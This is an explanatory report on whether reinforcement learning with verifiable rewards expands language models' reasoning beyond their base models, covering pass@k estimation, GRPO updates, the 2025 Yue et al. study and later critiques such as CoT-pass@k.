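# Whether reinforcement learning on language models is bounded by what the base model can already do

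## What is a base model, what does reinforcement learning do to it, and what is pass@k?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm makes the right attempts more probable. This training accounts for much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming, including that of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Few researchers doubt that it raises scores, but they disagree about what it adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the original model could already produce the right answers, since it also finds them if it gets a few hundred attempts per problem. Other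 researchers hold that the training can enable a model to find solutions it could not find before.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, developers feed it enormous quantities of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. It continues a question as it would any other text, so its output may be an answer, another question or nonsense.

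To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities and draws again, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred random draws, and a different draw near the start can change the rest of the solution, so the same model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

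A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model first computes a score z for each token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of e^(z_j / T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%. The draws concentrate on the most likely token as the temperature falls and spread out as it rises. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary a little because other requests in the same batch and differences between machines slightly change the scores. This variation matters little for the question of what training does, compared with the deliberate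 randomness of sampling.

For a given problem and temperature, a model has a success probability p, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. This probability can be close to 1 or close to 0. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming exercises on which one sample from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The debate over reinforcement learning is about how training changes p, especially on problems where p starts out very small.

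### One step of training

This report is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a separate network that predicts what people would prefer. RLVR uses a checking program instead. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

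An algorithm then uses these marks to update the model. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

Take a group of eight, the size that Yue and colleagues used in their own training runs. The current version of the model writes eight complete answers to one problem, and each of these is a rollout. The checker marks them, and say two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage:

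advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting the size of each step. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the step reinforces the mistake too. The updated model generates the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats, often for several hundred steps.

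Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much one such group teaches. With k correct rollouts out of G, the update points from the incorrect rollouts towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to the standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G. That is 0.5 when four of eight are right and 0.33 when one of eight is right. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, it is zero: there is nothing to compare, and the problem contributes no update at all. (Dividing by the standard deviation favours the lopsided groups. Without the division the size would go with the square of the same number, and a group with one success would count for 0.11 against 0.25 for an even split.)

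Groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers has this outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is 66% on a problem the model solves one time in twenty and 85% on a problem it solves one time in fifty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no update at group size eight. Larger groups help but take more computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. But 4% of the Big-Math problems had no correct answer among the 64 recorded attempts, and if the model always fails a problem, no group size will produce an update.

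In RLVR, the model trains only on answers it wrote itself, whereas in distillation it trains on answers written by a stronger model. This is the intuitive reason to expect a limit, but the argument is incomplete because all problems share the same parameters. A step that rewards a good rollout on one problem also shifts the probabilities of answers to every other problem, including those the model has never solved, and can make success on them more or less likely.

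### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Unlike the usual test score, the share of problems a model gets right in one attempt, it can distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it one time in fifty. Chen and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on translating pseudocode into programs and used it to evaluate Codex. A version of the model fine-tuned on stand-alone functions solved 37.7% of their 164 exercises with one sample each, and 77.5% when only one of 100 samples had to be correct.

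For one problem with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The Codex exercise with p = 0.005 has a pass@100 of 39%. With p = 0.17 it is practically 100%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate. They draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p in the formula looks natural, but it gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead count selections. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers out of the n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no correct answer. Hence the estimate

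1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. With ten samples, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%; the shortcut would have given 41%. The method assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

When k = n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sampled answer was correct and 0 if none was. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k they plotted, so the right-hand end of each curve is an average of these 0s and 1s. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions, a lucky or unlucky result on one problem shifts that average by more than three percentage points.

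A model's pass@k score also depends on the sampling temperature. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of the 100 has to be correct.

The same training run can raise pass@k at one value of k and lower it at another. In an invented example, a test has two problems, and training raises the success probability on problem A from 5% to 60% but lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0.05%.

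| Attempts (k) | A before | B before | Average before | A after | B after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 60% | 0.05% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 29% | 100% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores more than eight times as high. The curves cross at 22 attempts, and at 256 the starting model scores far higher because it almost always finds B by then, while the trained model seldom does. At 10,000 attempts the gap has nearly closed. The trained model is clearly the better choice for a user who wants one answer.

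The example also shows why a loss like the one on B is hard to undo. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight rollouts on B contains a success on about one visit in seven. At 0.05%, that falls to about one visit in 250, and the model learns nothing from B on the other visits.

### Sharpening and expansion

A model's solvable set is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples. Sharpening means raising the probability of correct answers that the starting model already produces at times, as happened on problem A. Expansion means adding problems to the set that the starting model did not solve with the same number of samples. Shrinkage means losing problems from the set, as happened with B at 256 attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, divide the literature into work that reports shrinkage and work that reports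 expansion, and they think both are partly right. Both can happen in one run, so an average over problems shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some entered the set at 256 samples while others left it.

Some authors use "sharpening" in a narrower sense. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) it means shifting a model towards the answers to which it already assigns the most confidence, without a checker. Karan and Du applied this idea by sampling from the base model in a way that favours whole answers with a high probability. Without any training, they came close to GRPO's single-attempt score on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, then fine-tuned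 models to match the distribution this method samples from, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Sharpening in this sense differs from RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, because likely answers are often but not always correct.

Whether a change counts as sharpening or expansion depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that training on other problems raises the chance of solving problem C in one attempt from 0.005% to 1%. With 256 attempts, the starting model has about a 1% chance of solving C and the trained model has a 92% chance. C has almost certainly entered the solvable set, so the change is expansion. With 20,000 attempts, the starting model would more likely than not have solved C too, so the same change is sharpening. Yao and colleagues put the threshold at 1/k, so raising a correct answer's probability from below 1/k to above it counts as expansion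 under pass@k.

No number of failures proves that p is zero. Because a finite sample cannot distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) defines what a model can do relative to a sampling method and a feasible budget. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so they base their case on budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts, which a laboratory can feasibly run. This convention is sensible, but it means that "the base model can already do this" is always a claim about a given number of attempts at a given temperature. Training also has its own budget. Qu observes that the base model may already be able to produce both a solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000, but only the more frequent one is likely to appear in a group of eight attempts.

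Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that is not a base model. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on a model that had already gone through instruction tuning, which is training on examples of questions with good answers. Yue and colleagues start their main mathematics experiments from base models, but they start their coding experiments from an instruction-tuned model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model tends to be unstable and less effective for coding. If a run starts from a distilled model and stays within that model's solvable set, that limit is partly a result of training on a stronger teacher's outputs. The choice of starting model may even determine the result. Qu reports an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mainly sharpened the model, while reinforcement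 learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints also raised scores at high k.

Models released as "base" are usually trained on more than raw text. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), developers now mix instruction-style examples and synthetic reasoning data into the late part of pretraining, and DeepSeek reported that adding five million instruction samples at that point brought gains comparable to those of supervised fine-tuning. Some of the ability a base model shows in a pass@k test may therefore come from this data.

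## What did the 2025 study find when it gave base models hundreds of attempts?

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released a paper comparing models before and after RLVR. They measured each model's pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If RLVR taught new kinds of reasoning, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get. In almost all of the comparisons, the base model caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts and then overtook the trained model.

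Others had seen signs of this before. *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in 2024, in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics tests. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang, Baek and colleagues found that pass@k fell quickly during training and did not recover, but they tested only one model, with half a billion parameters, on school word problems. Yue and colleagues repeated the comparison across many models and tasks.

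### The models, the tests and the number of attempts

For mathematics the group mostly used trained models that other teams had already released. SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project, had run GRPO directly on base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and on Meta's Llama-3.1, with a reward for correct answers and nothing else. Oat-Zero, a second project, supplied one more model that does unusually well on AIME24. The group did its own training for the image tasks and for a comparison of algorithms. (In the names below, 7B means seven billion parameters.)

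| Task | Starting model | Training | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, GRPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code-R1, GRPO | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1, GRPO | MathVista, MathVision |
| Comparison of algorithms | Qwen2.5-7B | the group's own runs, six algorithms | Omni-MATH, MATH500 |

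The mathematics tests range from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the hard competition questions in AIME24 and the Olympiad set. SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models on GSM8K and the training portion of MATH, so their training problems were easier than those in the hardest tests. Different training data might have led to a different result, and the runs trained on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, give some idea of whether it would.

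Both models in a pair answered at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The group chose 0.6 because the base model performs worse above a temperature of 1.0, where its text starts to become incoherent, while the trained model's performance changes little with temperature. The largest number of attempts per problem, k, was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva and 1,024 for AMC23 and AIME24. On the Olympiad set it was 128 for the Qwen models and 1,024 for the weaker Llama.

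Researchers usually include a few solved examples in a base model's prompt to show what form the answer should take. Yue and colleagues left the examples out and gave both models the prompt used in the reinforcement learning run. The base model often responded with badly formatted or nonsensical text. Because this handicapped only the base model, it makes the finding at large k more convincing. It also makes the gain at k = 1 harder to interpret, because part of that gain may come from learning to stay on the question and put the answer where the checker can find it.

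### Where the curves cross

With one attempt per problem, the trained models always outscore their base models, sometimes by a lot. The Oat-Zero model averages 43.4% on AIME24, while its base model scores below 10%. But the base model's score rises faster with more attempts and ends up higher than the trained model's. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model leads its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

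The group also plotted how often each model solves each problem, which shows where the reversal comes from. After training, the 7B model solves many more Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer problems just one time in ten or one time in five, but there are also more problems it never solves. The average score goes up because the model's success rate rises on more problems than it falls on.

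The results were similar for code and images. The code result is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess almost never does. The trained coding model does better on the first attempt, but its curve flattens while its starting model's curve is still climbing at 128 samples. For images, the group trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and removed the multiple-choice questions from both tests, because a model with 128 attempts at a four-option question could get it right by guessing.

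Averages don't show which problems changed, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved in two cases. On AIME24, the 7B base model solves 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solves 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solves 23 and the trained model solves 20, losing four of the original 23 and gaining one, number 430.

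In the paper, Yue and colleagues summarize this analysis by saying that the base model can also solve the problems the trained model solves. On their project page, they say more strongly that if the base model can't solve a problem, the trained model can't either. Problem 430 is a counterexample at the number of samples they used. In a later conference talk, they said instead that there are "very few problems" that only the trained model solves, which is what their lists support.

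The lists are short, so it's easy to read too much into them in either direction. If the two models were equally good at this number of attempts, a problem that only one of them solves would be equally likely to fall to either. A split at least as lopsided as four to nil would then occur one time in eight, and one at least as lopsided as four to one about three times in eight. Pooling the two lists gives eight losses against one gain, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 26. The lists are therefore decent evidence that these models lost some problems, but very weak evidence about how often training adds one.

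The project page also describes a test on four AIME24 problems. AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported that their model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, solved these problems, while its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed them in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last one after 5,120.

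They take this as a sign of how much the starting model can still do, and that's fair. But on the last problem, the training run could hardly have learned the solution by finding it by chance. If the starting model succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts, a group of eight rollouts would contain a success on roughly one visit to the problem in 640. Yet the trained model solved it within 64 attempts, presumably because what it learned on other problems carried over. This counts as expansion at 64 samples and as sharpening at 5,120, but in practice the difference between the two models is very large.

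### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A high pass@1024 on AIME24 therefore does not by itself show that a model can reason its way to the answer. The researchers concede that the figure is noisy on AIME24, but defend it on the grounds that they read the solutions.

The study checked the reasoning behind correct answers on the problems where guessing is most likely to matter, those a model solved at least once but in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. At least one correct answer had sound reasoning on 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the image tasks, the figure was seven out of eight for both models.

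The group first filtered AIME24 to remove problems they judged guessable. They had the 7B base model answer each problem many times without showing any working, and dropped the problem if the model was sometimes right but in fewer than 5% of tries. They kept problems it often got right this way, reasoning that those were simply easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, and the curves kept their shape on the remaining 18. The base model solved seven of these 18 only rarely. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had a sound solution. The trained model solved six only rarely, and four of those had a sound solution.

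Some correct answers on the hardest test were lucky guesses, perhaps on one problem in six for the base model and one in three for the trained model, though the counts are too small for these fractions to mean much. They don't suggest that guessing helped the base model more, and the GSM8K check found almost no guesses.

What counted as sound was a matter of judgement, however. The paper prints one of the base model's successes on AIME24, a question about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model makes two attempts that end in contradictions, notices both times that something is wrong, and tries again. The third attempt ends at 73, the right answer. On the way it adds up 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 as 805 when the sum is 905. The two mistakes cancel exactly. The method is right, and a lenient teacher would give most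 of the marks, but it's an odd choice for a showpiece of correct reasoning. (The second printed solution, a counting problem about digits in a grid, is a better specimen.)

### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

That the base model solves the same problems doesn't mean that it solves them in the same way. Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reasoning paths themselves were there before training, and they test it with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens,

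perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum over all tokens of log P(token | problem and the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

The group picked two AIME24 problems at random and had the 7B base model and its trained version write 16 answers to each. They then computed how predictable each answer was for the base model. The trained model's answers were about as predictable as the most predictable of the base model's own.

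This fits sharpening well, but two problems are weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, and a solution may depend on one unusual step. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens, about as long as the two solutions in the paper, has a perplexity of 1.20. If one token is replaced with a decisive idea to which the base model gives a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity rises only to 1.21. That change is too small to see in a plot, yet the base model would take that step only once in every 100,000 times it reached that point. The test can rule out that training produces a wholly foreign style of reasoning, but it can't show that the base model would have found the particular solution in any realistic number of attempts. That claim has to rest on the pass@k counts.

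Consistent with the perplexity test, Yue and colleagues cite three earlier papers which found that reflective habits, such as stopping to check a result, come from the base model and not from reinforcement learning. In the resident problem above, for example, the model catches its own contradictions without having had any reinforcement learning.

### Six algorithms and a longer run

To check whether the released models had been badly trained, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms. Besides PPO and GRPO, covered in the previous section, they used RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO, which differ mainly in how they calculate the baseline against which a rollout counts as good or bad, or in which groups of rollouts they keep. They trained on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems whose answers a program can check, and tested on another 821 from the same source and on MATH500, a different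 kind of test. Each training step used 128 problems with eight rollouts each at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
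| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

I find it hard to square this table with the paper's statement that base models surpass trained ones at large k on every benchmark.

With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models score above the base model on MATH500. The largest gain, RLOO's, is only six problems out of 500, but the base model already solves about 481, which leaves little room to improve. On the Omni-MATH test, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ score slightly above the base model, and the largest loss is DAPO's 2.1 points. Overall, the trained models roughly tie with the base model at 256 attempts and more than double its score with one attempt.

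The picture changes when training goes on. The GRPO row in the table comes from step 150, and the group continued that run to step 450:

| GRPO run | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
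| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

By the end of training, the model's score on the Omni-MATH test with 256 attempts per problem has fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems. This is the paper's clearest evidence of shrinkage, because over the same run the model's score with many attempts falls steadily while its score with one attempt rises.

But the first column suggests a less general explanation. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 rises by 16.4 points on its training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones. With 128 problems per step from a pool of 2,000, it has gone through each problem about 29 times by step 450. Much of the later training may have gone into memorizing particular problems, and it's unclear whether a run with a larger and more varied pool would lose as much.

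The same arithmetic gives about 230 rollouts per problem over the whole run, slightly fewer than the 256 attempts the base model gets in the test. If the base model finds a problem's solution once in 10,000 attempts, and that rate doesn't change during training, the chance that the solution comes up at all during the run is about 2%. So it's not surprising that direct practice added few problems to the solvable set here.

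Yue and colleagues also measure how much of the base model's potential training converts into reliable answers. Their sampling efficiency gap is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. It would be zero if the trained model always solved every problem that the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts. They report that the gap stays above 40 points for all the algorithms, and conclude that current methods are far from optimal. In their table, the gap is above 40 points on the Omni-MATH test, where it runs from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax, but only 21 to 23 points on MATH500. Zero may also be the wrong target, because a checker picks out the right answer from the base model's 256 attempts, whereas the trained model has to be right on its own.

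They then changed parts of the recipe one at a time:

- With 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, pass@128 improved slightly, though the base model still won in the end. The group had the computing power for only 220 steps at this setting, and the model had not finished learning, so the comparison is not a clean one.
- With a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 came out much lower. This is strange, since a penalty of that kind ought to preserve the starting model's variety, and the authors don't explain it.
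- Training makes a model's output less random. To see if this alone explained the losses at large k, the group raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's at 0.6. On AMC23 that took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model did slightly better than before and still fell short of the base model, so lost randomness explains part of the shrinkage but not all of it.

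### The distilled model

Yue and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with distillation. This is an important control because if no kind of training could raise the curve at large k, the result would reflect pass@k more than reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models derived from it: an instruction-tuned version, the Oat-Zero model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's curve lies well above the base model's at every k plotted. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model has.

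The control shows that a 7B model can solve more problems at large k after distillation, and that the metric can detect the gain. It is weaker as a general contrast between distillation and RLVR, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a much larger model that owes its own reasoning skill in large part to RLVR. It is still unknown whether the teacher gained anything at large k from RLVR. The study's project page mentions work in progress on that question, comparing DeepSeek-V3's base model with R1-Zero, the version trained from it by reinforcement learning alone.

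### What the authors concluded

In the paper, Yue and colleagues write that the abilities of RLVR-trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". They are more careful on the project page, where they answer a question about whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. They write "we're not making such a strong claim" and say that bigger models and more training data could change the outcome. They also stress that RLVR is useful in practice.

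Yue and colleagues explain the limit by comparing language models with Go programs. AlphaGo found moves that surprised professional players, and programs of that family can keep improving by playing. In their talk, the researchers put the space of possibilities at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's answer. The second space is too large to search from scratch, so RLVR relies on pretraining to produce sensible attempts. As a result, nearly all the attempts resemble what the base model would have written anyway, and the rest are mostly nonsense that earns no reward. According to rough numbers on the project page, if the base model finds a solution once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, reinforcement learning might find it with millions of samples, but at one in ten billion, it almost certainly won't.

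This is a limit on exploration, and better exploration could move it. As a stopgap, the authors suggest starting from a distilled model, because it makes better attempts. For the longer term, they suggest more training data and computing power, rewards for partial progress, and tasks in which a model uses tools and gets information back over many turns before it answers. In the current setup, the model answers once and is graded. They tested none of these ideas, and their own runs were short, leaving others to study what happens over thousands of steps.

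The researchers' only larger-scale test is preliminary. In the talk, they compared Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that the French company Mistral trained with reinforcement learning and no distillation, with its starting model. They reported that their conclusion also held for this "near-frontier" system. The paper doesn't include this comparison, and all the models in it have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

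The finding spread in a stronger form than the paper's tables support. The award committee of NeurIPS (2025), a major machine learning conference, made the paper a runner-up for best paper and praised it as a "critically important negative finding" about the belief that RLVR elicits new reasoning. It wrote that training improves sampling efficiency "without expanding the reasoning capacity already present in base models". The tables show that in short runs on small and mid-sized models, with eight rollouts per problem, training made models far more reliable but added hardly any problems to the solvable set, and removed some if it went on too long.

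## Does pass@k show what a model can do?

Yue and colleagues' conclusion depends on treating one success in several hundred attempts as a sign of ability. Critics reply that the success may be luck, that the number of attempts is arbitrary, that the tests are too easy, and that the models may have seen the problems before. Some of these objections weaken the evidence that base models can already solve the problems, while others weaken the evidence that training taught the models anything.

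### Right answers from wrong arguments

Because a mathematics checker compares only final answers, it counts a flawed argument that ends on the right number as a success, and more attempts produce more of these false successes. For *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the Minerva model, Google researchers read by hand solutions to problems where the right answer had come up only once. The method was plainly wrong in 16% of the solutions, and another 16% had the right idea but contained a minor mistake. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues found flawed solutions with right answers across models, tests and sampling methods, and concluded that scores based on many attempts are especially prone to them.

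Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. They call the measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the working a model writes before its answer. If a model writes n answers to a problem and d of them have both the right result and sound working, then

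CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

This is the usual estimate of pass@k with a stricter count of successes. Because there were many thousands of solutions to check, an 8B language model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 judged each one three times. The researchers plotted the results under three rules, which required at least one, at least two or all three judgments to approve a solution.

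They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR training, on five tests with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up with the trained model and sometimes overtakes it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stays clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, however many attempts both models get. The difference is small on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model shows no improvement on Minerva.

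The base model can reach a correct answer by luck even when its reasoning is badly wrong. In one problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B treats the rhombus as a square without justification, wrongly places the crossing point on the hyperbola, and still gets the correct answer, 480. In a problem about a tetrahedron, it fills a determinant with wrong entries, never evaluates it, and gives the correct answer, 104.

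Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If α is larger than β, sound rollouts get a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and one sound rollout in five, the average advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. But the argument only works if some rollouts are sound to start with, so it describes sharpening.

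This training does not remove lucky answers either. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the answers still had flawed working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of such answers from Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a model trained on final answers. In one, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but its answer is still correct because the question asks only for |x|. In another, it writes several confused steps and then gives x = 1003 without deriving it.

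CoT-pass@k is reliable only if its judge catches errors in the working, and Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found that the judge often misses them. They damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. When they changed one number in the middle of the working, the judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 92% of the solutions, compared with 90% of the undamaged ones. Two larger judges also accepted the damaged solutions as often as the undamaged ones. Deleting the last quarter of the working made little difference either. The larger judges' verdicts depended mostly on whether the final answer was right and agreed with the working.

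The judges do reject some solutions, though. On Qwen2.5 models, the generation that Wen and colleagues tested, pass@64 exceeded CoT-pass@64 by 19.7 points on average. On newer models the gap was 4.1. Perhaps the judges catch large errors like the rhombus one and miss small ones. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as an error, which may penalise a base model for being terse. So the advantage that Wen and colleagues report on the AIME tests is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found sound reasoning behind most rare successes, but they covered smaller models and few problems.

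### How many attempts count as ability?

Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a solution if k were large enough. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the reason: the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing. The claim that a base model "could eventually" solve something is therefore empty without a stated budget. (Top-p sampling complicates this, because it rules out the least likely tokens. A solution that needs one of them never appears, however many attempts the model gets.)

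Wu and colleagues therefore call a problem accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 0.3%.

In their own comparisons, which model does better can depend on k. They compared a 1.5B model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning with the distilled model it started from. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solves 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solves 40% and the trained model 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model leads by 96% to 12% with one attempt, and both reach 100% with 2,048. On a harder variant with 20 vertices, the trained model leads at every number of attempts they tried.

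A small k can also make a trained model appear to have gained new ability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, using eight attempts per problem. He then examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Given 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when he generated the answers again. Nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three held up as real differences in physics. Of a further 23 cases, two held up.

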